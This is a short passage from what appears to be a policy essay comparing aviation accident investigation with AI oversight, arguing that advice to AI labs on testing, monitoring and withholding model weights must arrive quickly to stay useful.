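Slow advice is also less useful to a lab. The DHC-3 first flew in 1951 and is still in service, so a better manual protects passengers even if it arrives three years after a crash. A lab may replace its main model several times in that time. Recommendations about how a company tests and monitors its models would stay useful for longer than those about a single model. Advice against publishing a model's weights, the files needed to run it, has to arrive before the release because the company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.
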